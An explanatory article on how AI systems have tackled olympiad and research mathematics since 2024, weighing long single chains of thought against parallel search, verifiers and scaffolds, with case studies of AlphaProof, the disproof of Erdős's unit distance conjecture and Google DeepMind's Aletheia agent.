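# Hours-long AI reasoning on olympiad and research mathematics since 2024

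## What it means for a model to reason for hours

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, about three quarters of an English word on average. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Most of this training is reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt many problems and strengthens the tendencies that led to good results. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made the approach widely known, and its chains of thought took seconds or minutes. By the end of 2026, people working with later models had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis.

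A model may get further simply because it has hours instead of seconds to reason, but developers rarely run one model once and wait. They also run many copies, have some copies check the work of others, supply software tools, choose the problems, and train new models in between. Separating the effect of longer reasoning from these other factors requires a few concepts and some arithmetic.

### Why a model has to write in order to think

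Nearly all current language models are transformers. To produce a token, a transformer passes the text so far through a stack with a fixed number of layers. Each layer does an enormous amount of arithmetic in parallel, but the layers run one after another. The program appends the resulting token to the text and starts again from the bottom layer. Results move only upwards through the stack, so a conclusion that emerges in the top layers can reach the bottom ones only as a written token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, call the chain of thought a bottleneck because any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to go through it.

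Serial thinking is reasoning in which each step builds on the steps before it, so extra machines cannot speed it up. Some tasks look serial but can be done in parallel. For example, the obvious way to find out whether a row of a thousand 0s and 1s has an even or odd number of 1s is to go along the row keeping a running tally, which takes a thousand steps. But *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer can combine neighbouring digits into pairs in its first layer, the pairs into fours in its second, and so on. This takes ten layers for a thousand digits. In repeated squaring, each step squares the previous result and keeps the remainder after dividing by some large fixed number. Nobody knows a general way to get the thousandth result without going through the ones before it.

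A theorem in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows how writing out intermediate steps expands what a transformer can compute. With a fixed number of layers, limited numerical precision and no chain of thought, a transformer can solve only a narrow class of highly parallelizable problems. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. The theorem covers what a transformer could compute with the right internal settings, which training may not find. In the paper's experiments, though, chain of thought sharply raised accuracy on repeated squaring and similar tasks, especially in models with few layers.

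Models do some serial work between tokens. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the longest chain of elementary operations behind a single token has at most 4,490 steps in the one-billion-parameter version and 11,662 in the 27-billion-parameter version, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, find that a closely related measure has grown only slowly in recent years among models with downloadable weights. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of GPT-6 Astra, the company's September 2026 flagship, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, longer chains of thought account for nearly all the growth in serial reasoning since GPT-4, and the number of tokens is a fair measure of it. That measure would fail for designs that pass hidden numerical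 states from one token to the next instead of words, which Sheffield and colleagues expect could greatly increase the unwritten depth.

### From hours to tokens

*On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026), a note for mathematicians, assumes a typical speed of 50 tokens a second, so ten minutes of reasoning produces 30,000 tokens. The assumption holds up for recent models. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gives 54 tokens a second for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, and another of its tables gives 45. At 50 tokens a second, a model reasoning for 4.5 hours, the length of one International Mathematical Olympiad session, produces 810,000 tokens. That is about 600,000 words, roughly the length of *War and Peace*, and far more than in ordinary use. On Artificial Analysis's own benchmark, GPT-6 Astra takes an average of 19.2 minutes per task, according to *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence,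 Performance & Price Analysis*.

A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window serves as working memory and holds both the question and the chain of thought. Rybin puts the window of the models of spring 2026 at 400,000 tokens, which a run at 50 tokens a second would fill in about two and a quarter hours. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, enough for nearly six hours at the same speed, but it also lists a cap of 128,000 output tokens on a single response. If reasoning counts towards the cap, the longest unbroken response a customer can get at that speed lasts about 43 minutes, and 4.5 hours of work takes seven responses in a row. The limits may be different inside a developer's own laboratory.

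Long runs therefore usually depend on some way of clearing the model's memory and carrying on, commonly compaction. The UK AI Security Institute's web page *Compaction* describes a simple form used in its testing software. When the text reaches 90% of the context window, a model replaces the work so far with a summary and keeps the original instructions. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) presented the company's first model trained specifically for compaction, and claimed that it could work coherently over millions of tokens on a single task. People can't always read the compressed record. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the item that carries "key prior state and reasoning" into the next window is encrypted.

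A run with ten compactions is still one line of thought in the sense that matters for serial thinking, since the later steps build on the earlier conclusions. But compaction can lose important detail. A failed approach that took an hour may shrink to a sentence, and a mistake can survive in the summary after the working that would have exposed it is gone. A mathematician who returns each morning to yesterday's notes has much the same problem.

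### Ways to spend computing on a problem

Test-time compute is all the computation used on a problem after training, whether in one run or many. The simplest way to use more of it is to generate a longer chain of thought. The next simplest is parallel sampling, which means running several attempts at once and then choosing among them or combining them.

OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports three results on that year's AIME, any of which could be quoted as the model's score. The AIME is a fifteen-question exam for strong American high-school students that asks for numerical answers without proofs. o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt at each problem, 83% when the most common answer among 64 attempts counted, and 93% when a trained scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts and picked the best.

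Extra attempts help only if something can tell the good ones from the bad. A common statistic, pass@k, ignores this difficulty. It is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so a problem counts as solved even if nothing identifies the one right answer among a thousand wrong ones. In a programming example from the o1 announcement, a version of the model with further training attempted the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where the rules allow 50 submissions per problem. It generated many candidate programs for each problem, used tests and a scoring function to select 50, and scored 213 points; a random choice would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score rose to 362, above the gold-medal threshold, so the model had generated good programs that the system could not pick out under contest rules.

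A verifier is a person, model or program that judges whether a solution is right. Some of the strictest verifiers use Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a mathematical proof step by step. With a verifier, a system can work in rounds in which a model writes a proof, the verifier points out problems, and the model revises it. The system can also search by generating many candidate ideas, steps or solutions and keeping those that pass a test. Rybin adds a simple variation, telling different copies of the model to try different branches of mathematics.

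An agent is a model that runs in a loop, using tools (a calculator, a programming environment, a library of papers) and acting on what they return. Several agents can split a problem. The scaffold is the program that prompts the model, gives it tools, passes work between runs and asks for revisions.

It can be hard to tell from outside which of these a system uses, so a report that "the model thought for two hours" may describe one run or fifty parallel runs. Rybin thinks that GPT-5.5 Pro and Google's Gemini Deep Think each run roughly 5 to 100 copies of an ordinary reasoning model and merge the results, but he is inferring this, since neither company has published the structure. Google DeepMind has confirmed the general idea for Deep Think. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes the system as exploring and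 combining several possible solutions simultaneously, rather than following a single linear chain of thought.

Three quantities help to keep such reports straight. Total compute is everything the system spends, which one can count roughly in tokens. Elapsed time is what the clock on the wall shows. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps behind the result. Suppose that three teams each have 810,000 tokens to spend, at 50 tokens a second:

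| Arrangement | Total tokens | Elapsed time | Greatest possible serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 810,000 | 4.5 hours | 810,000 tokens |
| Nine rounds in a row, each with three parallel runs of 30,000 tokens | 810,000 | 90 minutes | 270,000 tokens |
| 27 parallel runs of 30,000 tokens | 810,000 | 10 minutes | 30,000 tokens |

At GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $50 per million output tokens, every row costs about $40, so readers cannot infer the arrangement from the cost alone. But $4,000 of output in one afternoon, at that speed and price, is about a hundred runs' worth of text, so no single line of thought can account for more than about a hundredth of it.

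The last column gives only an upper limit on depth, because a long run need not be deep. OpenAI says reinforcement learning taught o1 to try a different approach when the current one isn't working. If a run drops eight approaches and succeeds with the ninth, it has spent most of its tokens searching, and the final proof may depend on only a fraction of the earlier work. Likewise, if each of the nine rounds ignores the previous one, the depth falls back to 30,000. Multiplying elapsed time by writing speed can therefore rule out a long chain of dependent reasoning but can't show that one occurred.

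### The attribution question

A mathematical result can depend on one long line of thought, but also on parallel attempts, teams of agents, checkers, human choices and training. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect the length of reasoning to matter. They compare a stack of easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard puzzle that takes the same total computation. In the easy puzzles, many blanks can be filled in independently, so more processors finish them faster. In the hard one, each blank depends on others, so the extra processors sit idle. They argue that mathematical question answering is probably of the hard kind, and that more parallel computing cannot replace more sequential steps on such problems.

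I would not rely too heavily on that argument for research mathematics, because Liu and colleagues limit it in two ways. Their claims concern the worst cases of a type of problem, and most instances that come up in practice may still split into parallel parts. They also exclude problems so hard that the number of possibilities dominates the computation. Looking for an unknown proof can be like that. Each step is easy to check once written down, but the right idea has to be found among very many wrong ones, and a thousand copies of a model can share that search. Theory doesn't settle the question, so the evidence has to come from what the systems did.

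Whether AI systems succeed mainly through parallel work or through long chains of reasoning matters partly because people can already work in parallel. Mathematicians divide labour, try rival approaches and referee one another's papers. If AI systems succeed mainly by doing the same with more workers, their results resemble those of a very large and cheap research group. But adding people to a group doesn't speed up a chain of reasoning in which every step depends on the one before. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes 2,250 words a minute, about fifteen times the pace of ordinary speech. A person reasoning aloud would need some 67 hours, or a little over eight full working days, to get through what the model writes in 4.5 hours. The comparison is crude, because people do much of their thinking without words and models can be long-winded. Still, the model's advantage in this kind of reasoning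 is that it works faster and doesn't stop overnight. A person could manage a chain of thought as long as the one a model produces in an afternoon, but neither a person nor a committee could match its pace.

If depth matters most, the main limit is speed, and Liu and colleagues accordingly call for faster processors as well as more of them. If breadth and checking matter more, anyone with a large enough budget can get results from existing models. If training matters most, a model without the necessary training will gain little from either long runs or many runs.

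### The starting point in 2024

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students from around the world face six problems in two 4.5-hour sessions. Before July 2024, the best AI systems had usually solved only a few of the easier problems from past contests, according to Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. That month, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of that year's six problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a score of 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee, graded the solutions.

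AlphaGeometry 2, a specialist system, solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version of it. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. It did not solve either of the two combinatorics problems.

Human experts first translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a general language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, produced hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then looked for proofs using a tree search. At each point in an unfinished proof, a neural network proposed next moves and estimated how hard the rest would be, Lean carried out the moves and rejected the invalid ones, and the program focused on the most promising branches. AlphaProof also kept training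 during the contest. It generated variants of each problem, some simpler and some more general, tried to prove them, learned from the proofs that Lean accepted, and returned to the original. This took two to three days for each of the three problems.

Little of AlphaProof's three days of work resembled a long chain of thought. Hubert and colleagues tested the system on past Olympiad problems outside geometry. It solved 33.2% with two minutes per problem on one TPU, Google's chip for AI work. Twelve hours of search per problem on one TPU, 360 times the computing, raised that to 43.7%. Training on variants of each problem, which took an average of 500 chip-days per problem, raised it to 58.3%. The silver medal came from search, an outside checker and extra training, after people had translated the problems into formal language.

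OpenAI's o1 followed in September and reasoned in ordinary language, without a proof checker. On the day of its release, Jason Rute pointed out that AlphaProof kept learning at test time, while o1 had only its chain of thought. He was writing in *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*, a discussion that van Doorn (2024) opened on the Lean users' forum. o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o. This gap does not measure the value of thinking longer, because o1 had also been trained to use a chain of thought. OpenAI's charts show accuracy rising with both this training and longer thinking.

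OpenAI's o1 was also still weak at writing proofs. Forum members gave the preview version a graduate algebra exercise, which was to prove that a group is finite exactly when it has finitely many subgroups. It thought for 296 seconds, the longest time anyone there reported. George Tsoukalas gave it the Lean version of a problem from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. OpenAI had used the same problem to demonstrate the model's reasoning in English, but the model left the intricate parts of the Lean proof blank.

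### Milestones since then

- July 2025: Gemini Deep Think earns a gold-medal score at the Olympiad within the 4.5-hour limit, as Luong and Lockhart report, and OpenAI announces the same score.
- 20 May 2026: OpenAI announces that one of its models has disproved the unit distance conjecture, a central conjecture of discrete geometry.
- September 2026: OpenAI releases a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.
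- 6 October 2026: OpenAI announces a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a stepping stone to the full one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.
- 20 November 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he developed with the company's model Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean.
- 21 November 2026: two Lean organisations certify that proof after independent checks, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

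## The view that one long line of thought does most of the work

Researchers at OpenAI have argued since o1 that a model solves harder problems mainly by thinking for longer, and that training matters because it teaches the model to stay coherent over that time. Noam Brown, Hunter Lightman and Ilge Akkaya made an early version of the argument on a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital about the making of o1, where they discussed how the model backtracks and how its results improve with more test-time compute. In July 2025 their colleague Alexander Wei, announcing OpenAI's Olympiad result on the social network X, described the progress as a ladder of benchmarks, ordered by how long a top human solver needs for one problem:

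| Benchmark | Kind of problem | Time for a top human solver |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | About 0.1 minutes |
| MATH | School competition questions | About 1 minute |
| AIME | Harder competition questions with numerical answers | About 10 minutes |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Proofs | About 100 minutes |

Each level takes people ten times as long as the one below. Brown added that o1 had reasoned for seconds and the Olympiad model for hours.

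Coherence might matter so much because small error rates compound over a long argument. Suppose a model makes an unnoticed mistake in one step out of every hundred. A chain of 100 dependent steps is then correct 37% of the time, but a chain of 1,000 steps is correct only about one time in 23,000. If the error rate falls to one in a thousand, the longer chain is also correct 37% of the time. A tenfold gain in reliability therefore allows an argument ten times as long with the same chance of success, and extra hours help little without that reliability. In practice the odds are better, because a model that rereads its work can catch some of its mistakes.

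This kind of training is easy when the answer is a number, because a program can compare the model's answer with the right one, but proofs have no answer key. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei, Brown and Sheryl Hsu discuss using general-purpose reinforcement learning, without formal proof tools, on such hard-to-verify tasks.

Wei's ladder describes what happened up to 2025 well but explains it less well. It measures how long the problems take people rather than how long they take the models. The models that reached each new rung also had more and better training than earlier ones, so the ladder can't separate the effect of longer thinking from the effect of training. Stronger evidence for the view would be a hard problem that one model settled in a single long run, with some record of how it got there. The closest example is the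 disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026.

### Erdős's grid

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. With neighbouring points spaced 1 apart, nine points in a row give eight such pairs and a three-by-three grid gives 12, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains. In a large square grid with the same spacing, almost every point has four neighbours at distance 1. Each pair involves two points, so the grid has about 2n pairs.

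Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* illustrates the trick with the number 65, which is a sum of two squares in two ways: 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². If the grid spacing is 1/√65, then by Pythagoras, moving one step across and eight up covers a distance of exactly 1, as does moving four across and seven up. Counting swaps and changes of direction, each point has 16 neighbours at distance 1 instead of four, so a large grid has about 8n pairs. In a 16-by-16 grid, however, many of those neighbours would lie beyond the edge, and the spacing 1/√65 gives only 912 pairs, fewer than the 976 from a spacing of 1/5.

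The number 65 works so well because of its prime factors, 5 and 13. Both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and primes of that kind factor further in the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi with a and b whole and i the square root of −1. The factorizations are 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives products such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which are the two kinds of move in the grid. There are two factors to choose from for each prime, so t different primes give 2^t combinations. Quarter turns multiply that by four, which makes 16 for two primes.

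Every further choice needs a larger prime. The product of the primes can't be much larger than n, or the moves become longer than the grid is wide. So t can grow only about as fast as log n / log log n, and the number of pairs comes to n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. Since log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent approaches 1.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. Mathematicians write his bound as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows, so for any fixed positive δ, n^(1+δ) pairs should be impossible once n is large enough. The best proven upper limit, a constant times n^(4/3), is much higher and dates from 1984. Refuting the conjecture requires a single fixed δ above zero and arrangements of arbitrarily many points that reach n^(1+δ) pairs.

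### How the disproof works

Erdős used more and more primes in one number system, while the model's proof uses a fixed set of primes in larger and larger number systems. Arul Shankar draws this contrast in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a companion paper by nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom.

The number systems are number fields, which are formed by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the ordinary fractions. A field's degree is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its elements. The Gaussian integers belong to a field of degree 2, because a + bi takes two fractions. In that field, the prime 5 splits into one pair of mirror-image factors. In a well-chosen field of degree 2f, a single prime splits into f such pairs. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations for one prime and 2^(tf) for t primes, so increasing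 f gives more combinations without requiring larger primes.

The next step turns combinations into moves of length 1. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, starts by treating the plane as the complex numbers. Two points are then at distance 1 exactly when their difference, multiplied by its complex conjugate (its mirror image across the real axis), equals 1. Any nonzero complex number divided by its conjugate has length 1, so it can serve as such a difference. For example, (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5.

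In larger fields, the factors of a prime are usually ideals, which multiply like numbers but don't always correspond to one. Ideals fall into a finite number of classes, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class does correspond to a number. So the proof sorts the 2^(tf) combinations into classes, takes the class with the most combinations, and divides each combination in it by one fixed member. Each result corresponds to a number, and dividing that number by its mirror image gives a move of length 1. The moves are all different, and their number is at least 2^(tf) divided by the number of classes.

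If the number of classes grew too fast, no moves would be left. But in fields whose root discriminant (a measure of complexity relative to degree) stays bounded, there are at most H^f classes for some constant H. The number of moves therefore grows exponentially with f as long as 2^t > H.

The proof then needs infinitely many fields of growing degree, with bounded root discriminant and the same t primes splitting completely in all of them. They come from infinite class field towers, sequences of fields in which each extends the last without raising the root discriminant. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in 1964 that such towers exist. Roughly, a tower ends only if its symmetries satisfy enough constraints, and the number required grows with the square of the number of independent symmetries. A base field built from ℓ primes gives at least ℓ − 1 independent symmetries. In the model's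 version, forcing one more prime to split adds three constraints, so t can be proportional to ℓ² and the tower will still be infinite. Since log H grows only about as fast as ℓ log ℓ, 2^t exceeds H for large ℓ.

The rest of the proof is geometric. Each element of the field has f versions as a complex number, counting one from each mirror-image pair, so it marks a point in a space of f complex dimensions. The elements with a fixed common denominator form a lattice in that space. Each special move has length 1 in all f coordinates, so it takes most lattice points in a large enough window to other lattice points in it. (The lattice may have to be shifted first; an averaging argument shows that some position works.) The proof then projects the lattice points in the window onto the plane by keeping only one coordinate. No two points land on the same spot, because a nonzero element can't have a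 version equal to zero. Any two points that differ by a special move land exactly 1 apart.

The number of pairs per point grows exponentially in f, while the number of points, n, grows at most exponentially in f. The number of pairs per point is therefore at least n^δ for some fixed δ > 0, which refutes Erdős's conjecture.

The model's proof gives no value for δ. Alon and colleagues' simplified version uses a single splitting prime, such as 101, and a tower built from the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, which gives a δ of about 6 × 10^−38. Will Sawin, one of the nine, then raised δ to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). Even at n^1.014, multiplying the number of pairs per point by five takes 10^50 times as many points, but for any fixed δ > 0, n^(1+δ) eventually exceeds the number of pairs in Erdős's grid.

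### How the model produced it

OpenAI describes the model as a new general-purpose reasoning model. The company says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics, build a scaffold to search through proof strategies, or target this problem. OpenAI ran the model on a collection of Erdős problems to see whether it could contribute to research, and one of its answers was the disproof.

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, which presents the result, reproduces both the prompt and the model's final answer. The prompt, written by another AI system, called for a complete resolution, set out what a proof and a disproof would each have to establish, and said that partial progress would not count. Itgave disproof equal standing with proof, which few mathematicians did at the time. The final answer is less than three pages long. An AI grading pipeline judged it very likely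 correct before OpenAI's researchers examined it and sent a draft to outside experts.

In a footnote to the companion paper, Alon and colleagues say that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The grader was also used after the mathematics was finished. OpenAI says the pipeline selected a good answer and did not help to write it. This makes the result a much clearer example of one long line of thought producing the mathematics than AlphaProof's silver medal, where Lean checked every step of the search.

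This case is somewhat ambiguous. OpenAI has not disclosed how long the run took or how many tokens it used. A response that looks like a single attempt could also involve several copies of the model working in parallel, as Rybin suspects of GPT-5.5 Pro. A statement that no scaffold searched through proof strategies doesn't strictly rule that out. Scientific American mentions hundreds of pages of reasoning. At perhaps 800 tokens a page, 300 pages would be 240,000 tokens, which a model writing 50 tokens a second would finish in 80 minutes. If this was a single line of thought, it may have been no longer than one session at the Olympiad.

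### Where the idea appears

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* runs to about 125 pages. In the first six, the model considers Erdős's grid and then alternatives: points arranged like the corners of a many-dimensional cube, roots of unity, geometry over finite fields, graph colouring, and the rigidity of frameworks. It finds that none of them beats the grid or proves that the grid is best. It also notes that the best arrangements can always have algebraic coordinates, though perhaps of enormous degree. On page 6 it raises the possibility that this degree might be a source of counterexamples, adding that "number fields deserve a closer look."

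It comes close to the answer almost at once. By page 8 it is considering a small prime that splits completely in fields of high degree, and calculates that this would give far more unit distances than the n^(4/3) upper bound allows. It concludes that the calculation must be missing some loss. On page 9 it suggests that a tower of fields with bounded root discriminant might keep that loss under control. This is the central idea of the eventual proof, but it has no theorem to complete the argument and moves on.

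The model next spends a long stretch exploring another source of moves, the units of a number field. These are the elements that behave like whole numbers and whose inverses do too. The plan needs fields with many small units of a special kind, and the model can't show that any exist. On page 18 it dismisses the number-field construction as "a serious stress test rather than a solution". But while working on it, the model had set up the window in a high-dimensional space and checked that the projection to the plane never sends two points to the same place, and the final proof uses both.

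The whole construction is in place by pages 49 to 52. The model first looks for combinations of ideals that correspond directly to numbers, then settles for any class containing many combinations and divides through by one member. It also notes that the argument still works if the number of classes grows by a fixed factor for each unit of degree, but fails if that factor itself grows with the degree.

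Most of what follows is checking, much of it repetitive, but some of it matters. On page 85 the model works out an elementary argument for the estimate that had been in doubt. On page 119 it switches from towers built on the number 2, which had caused problems with the real numbers, to towers built on 3, which the published answer uses.

This is fairly good evidence of serial thinking, because the later steps build on the earlier ones and a failed approach supplied parts for the successful one. But the chain of dependent steps is much shorter than the document. The approaches on the first six pages hardly depend on one another, so several copies of a model, each told to start from a different branch of mathematics, could have tried them at the same time. Checks of a finished argument can also run in parallel. The part between page 6 and page 52 looks hardest to divide, and even that contains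 detours.

A rewritten summary also has limits as evidence. OpenAI calls it an abridged version, and according to Scientific American no outside expert had seen the original output. So nobody outside the company can tell how much reasoning lies behind a given paragraph, whether the editing removed other dead ends, or whether the pages come from one stream of text. The model works through the many-dimensional cube three times in the first ten pages, and later it repeatedly rederives the full construction. This repetition could come from a single careful run, from a run that lost details in compaction and had to recover them, or equally from several parallel runs that OpenAI's system had merged.

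### Why persistence could matter here

Sawin's mathematical explanation of why people had missed the construction supports the case for long thinking. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to replace the Gaussian integers with another fixed number field and let the number of points grow. In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Sawin shows that this leads back to Erdős's bound, whichever field one chooses. The bound improves only when the degree of the field also grows, so someone who tries one field after another sees no improvement and has no reason to expect any from a sequence of fields.

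This is awkward for any method that makes small changes and keeps the ones that score better, because the score doesn't improve until nearly everything is in place. It also discourages people. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample himself, using varying fields of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree grow but found the prospect frightening, since it takes a lot of time and often fails. He suggests that AI systems may have an edge because they can pursue such approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, made a similar point to Scientific American, saying that the model invented nothing fundamentally new but "executed like an amazing mathematician".

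Persistence need not mean a single run, though. A system could also persist by starting again a thousand times.

### The runs that failed

Melanie Matchett Wood, also among the nine, warns that the result leaves out all the times an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI has not disclosed how many problems were in its collection, how many times the model tried each one, or how many false proofs the grader accepted.

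The missing failures could be of two kinds, which would count against the view to different degrees. If the model had failed thousands of times on this problem before it succeeded once, the success would be due to repeated attempts and to the grader that spotted the good one. OpenAI's later tests make that unlikely. With the largest budget of test-time compute, the model solves the problem about half the time, according to Understanding AI's reading of the company's chart. At that rate, the chance that ten independent attempts would all fail is about one in a thousand. The first success may have come at a smaller budget and with more luck, but a large budget makes the result repeatable. It is a separate question whether the model used that budget for longer thinking or for parallel work.

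Failures on other problems are harder to discount, because OpenAI chose to announce this result out of an unknown number of attempts on other questions. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how often long thinking succeeds on open problems. The problem may also have been unusually well suited to long thinking. Wood believes that the experts who studied the solution would have found a counterexample if they had spent about as long looking for one. They had at most two weeks between the model's run and the announcement. If she is right, the problem belongs on Wei's ladder at days or weeks of work for the right team, rather than at the 80 years it stood open. That would still be well above the Olympiad's 100 minutes.

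Understanding AI reports that soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5, a weaker model already on general release, could also disprove the conjecture if he gave it a small hint. The right hint saves the model much of the search for a direction, but it still has to work out the argument. Ma's experiment therefore suggests that finding the direction was the larger obstacle, at least for GPT-5.5. In an interview summarized in Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, Brown says that GPT-5.5 can disprove the conjecture with enough scaffolding and compute, and he cites this as a sign of how much existing models can do that nobody has yet tried. So one of the leading advocates of longer thinking accepts that a good scaffold can make up for a weaker model on the best example of what longer thinking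 can do.

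## The view that many agents, search and checking do most of the work

If GPT-5.5 with enough scaffolding can reach a disproof that a stronger model produced from a single prompt, the length of one run may matter less than the scaffolding around it. This rival view holds that a single run is unreliable however long it lasts, and that the hardest results come from systems that explore widely, share partial results and discard errors.

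The best argument for this view is that errors compound. If a model makes an average of one unnoticed mistake per hundred steps, only about one 1,000-step argument in 23,000 is correct, so a system that can check only finished arguments has to write about 23 million steps for each success. If a perfect checker instead looks at the work after every 100 steps, the model has to redo only the faulty stretch. Each stretch comes out right 37% of the time, so it takes 2.7 attempts on average. All ten stretches then take about 2,700 steps, thousands of times fewer than before, even though the model still makes mistakes at the same rate.

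The finished argument is still 1,000 steps long, and its later steps depend on its earlier ones, so both views can accept that hard theorems need deep arguments. They disagree about whether a system completes such an argument by making fewer mistakes or by catching them early.

Real checkers make mistakes, which matter most when correct proofs are rare. Suppose that one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and that a checker accepts every correct proof but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of a hundred attempts, it will accept one correct proof and about five wrong ones. If a second checker with the same error rate then checked those proofs, about 80% of the ones it accepted would be correct, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's, and two copies of the same model may well miss the same gap.

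Even so, checking seems to help. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) cites a pipeline in which models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 repeatedly verified and refined their own proofs. The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, far more than the same models solved without it. But repeated rounds also use more computing, so checking isn't the only cause of the gain.

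### Aletheia

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a research agent that runs on Gemini Deep Think, is built around such a loop and works in ordinary mathematical language rather than Lean. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes a generator that writes a candidate solution and a verifier that looks for flaws. If the verifier finds none, the candidate becomes the final output. If it finds small flaws, a reviser repairs them and the loop continues. If it finds a critical flaw, the generator starts again. Aletheia can also search the web to check the literature, and it can report that it has failed.

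This loop adds depth as well as checking, because each revision responds to the previous criticism. It also seems to be more efficient than giving Deep Think more computing. On a benchmark of Olympiad-level proofs, Deep Think's score rose to about 90% with more computing, and Aletheia scored slightly higher with less. On Google DeepMind's internal set of PhD-level exercises, Deep Think reached about 38% and Aletheia about 46%. The web tools may account for some of the difference. Deep Think also explores several solutions in parallel, so the comparison is not with a single line of thought.

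In research mathematics, Aletheia's most substantial unaided result is a paper calculating eigenweights, constants that arise in arithmetic geometry. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) also reports a collaboration with mathematicians on systems of interacting particles, and a trial on 700 open problems from a database of Erdős's conjectures. Aletheia solved four of these problems autonomously. On its own scale of significance, Google DeepMind rates the eigenweights paper as "publishable quality" and all four Erdős solutions below that level.

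A better test of the verifier came in February 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' research whose solutions were not yet public. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the agent, each with a different base model. Both returned candidate proofs for the same six problems and none for the other four. For each of the six, most of the experts consulted accepted at least one proof, although two of the seven who judged Problem 8 thought its proof incomplete.

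For the headline score of six out of ten, the researchers used their own expertise to choose the better answer to each problem from the two versions. One version solved four problems and the other solved five. Experts accepted nine of the 12 candidates that passed Aletheia's checks. Of the three they rejected, one was based on a misreading of an ambiguous question and another lacked an adequate argument. The third, on Problem 7, used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, without the finiteness conditions that the rule needs. A final automated review had classed that proof as fixable and revised it, but did not remove the critical flaw.

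The other version solved Problem 7, which a textbook had listed as open before three mathematicians settled it in unpublished work. This took about ten times as much computing as anything the team had previously seen from Aletheia. Feng and colleagues say this was because the generator needed far more computation to produce a candidate solution, and the candidate needed more rounds to pass the verifier. Because both thinking and checking increased on the hardest problem Aletheia solved, its success can't be credited to either alone.

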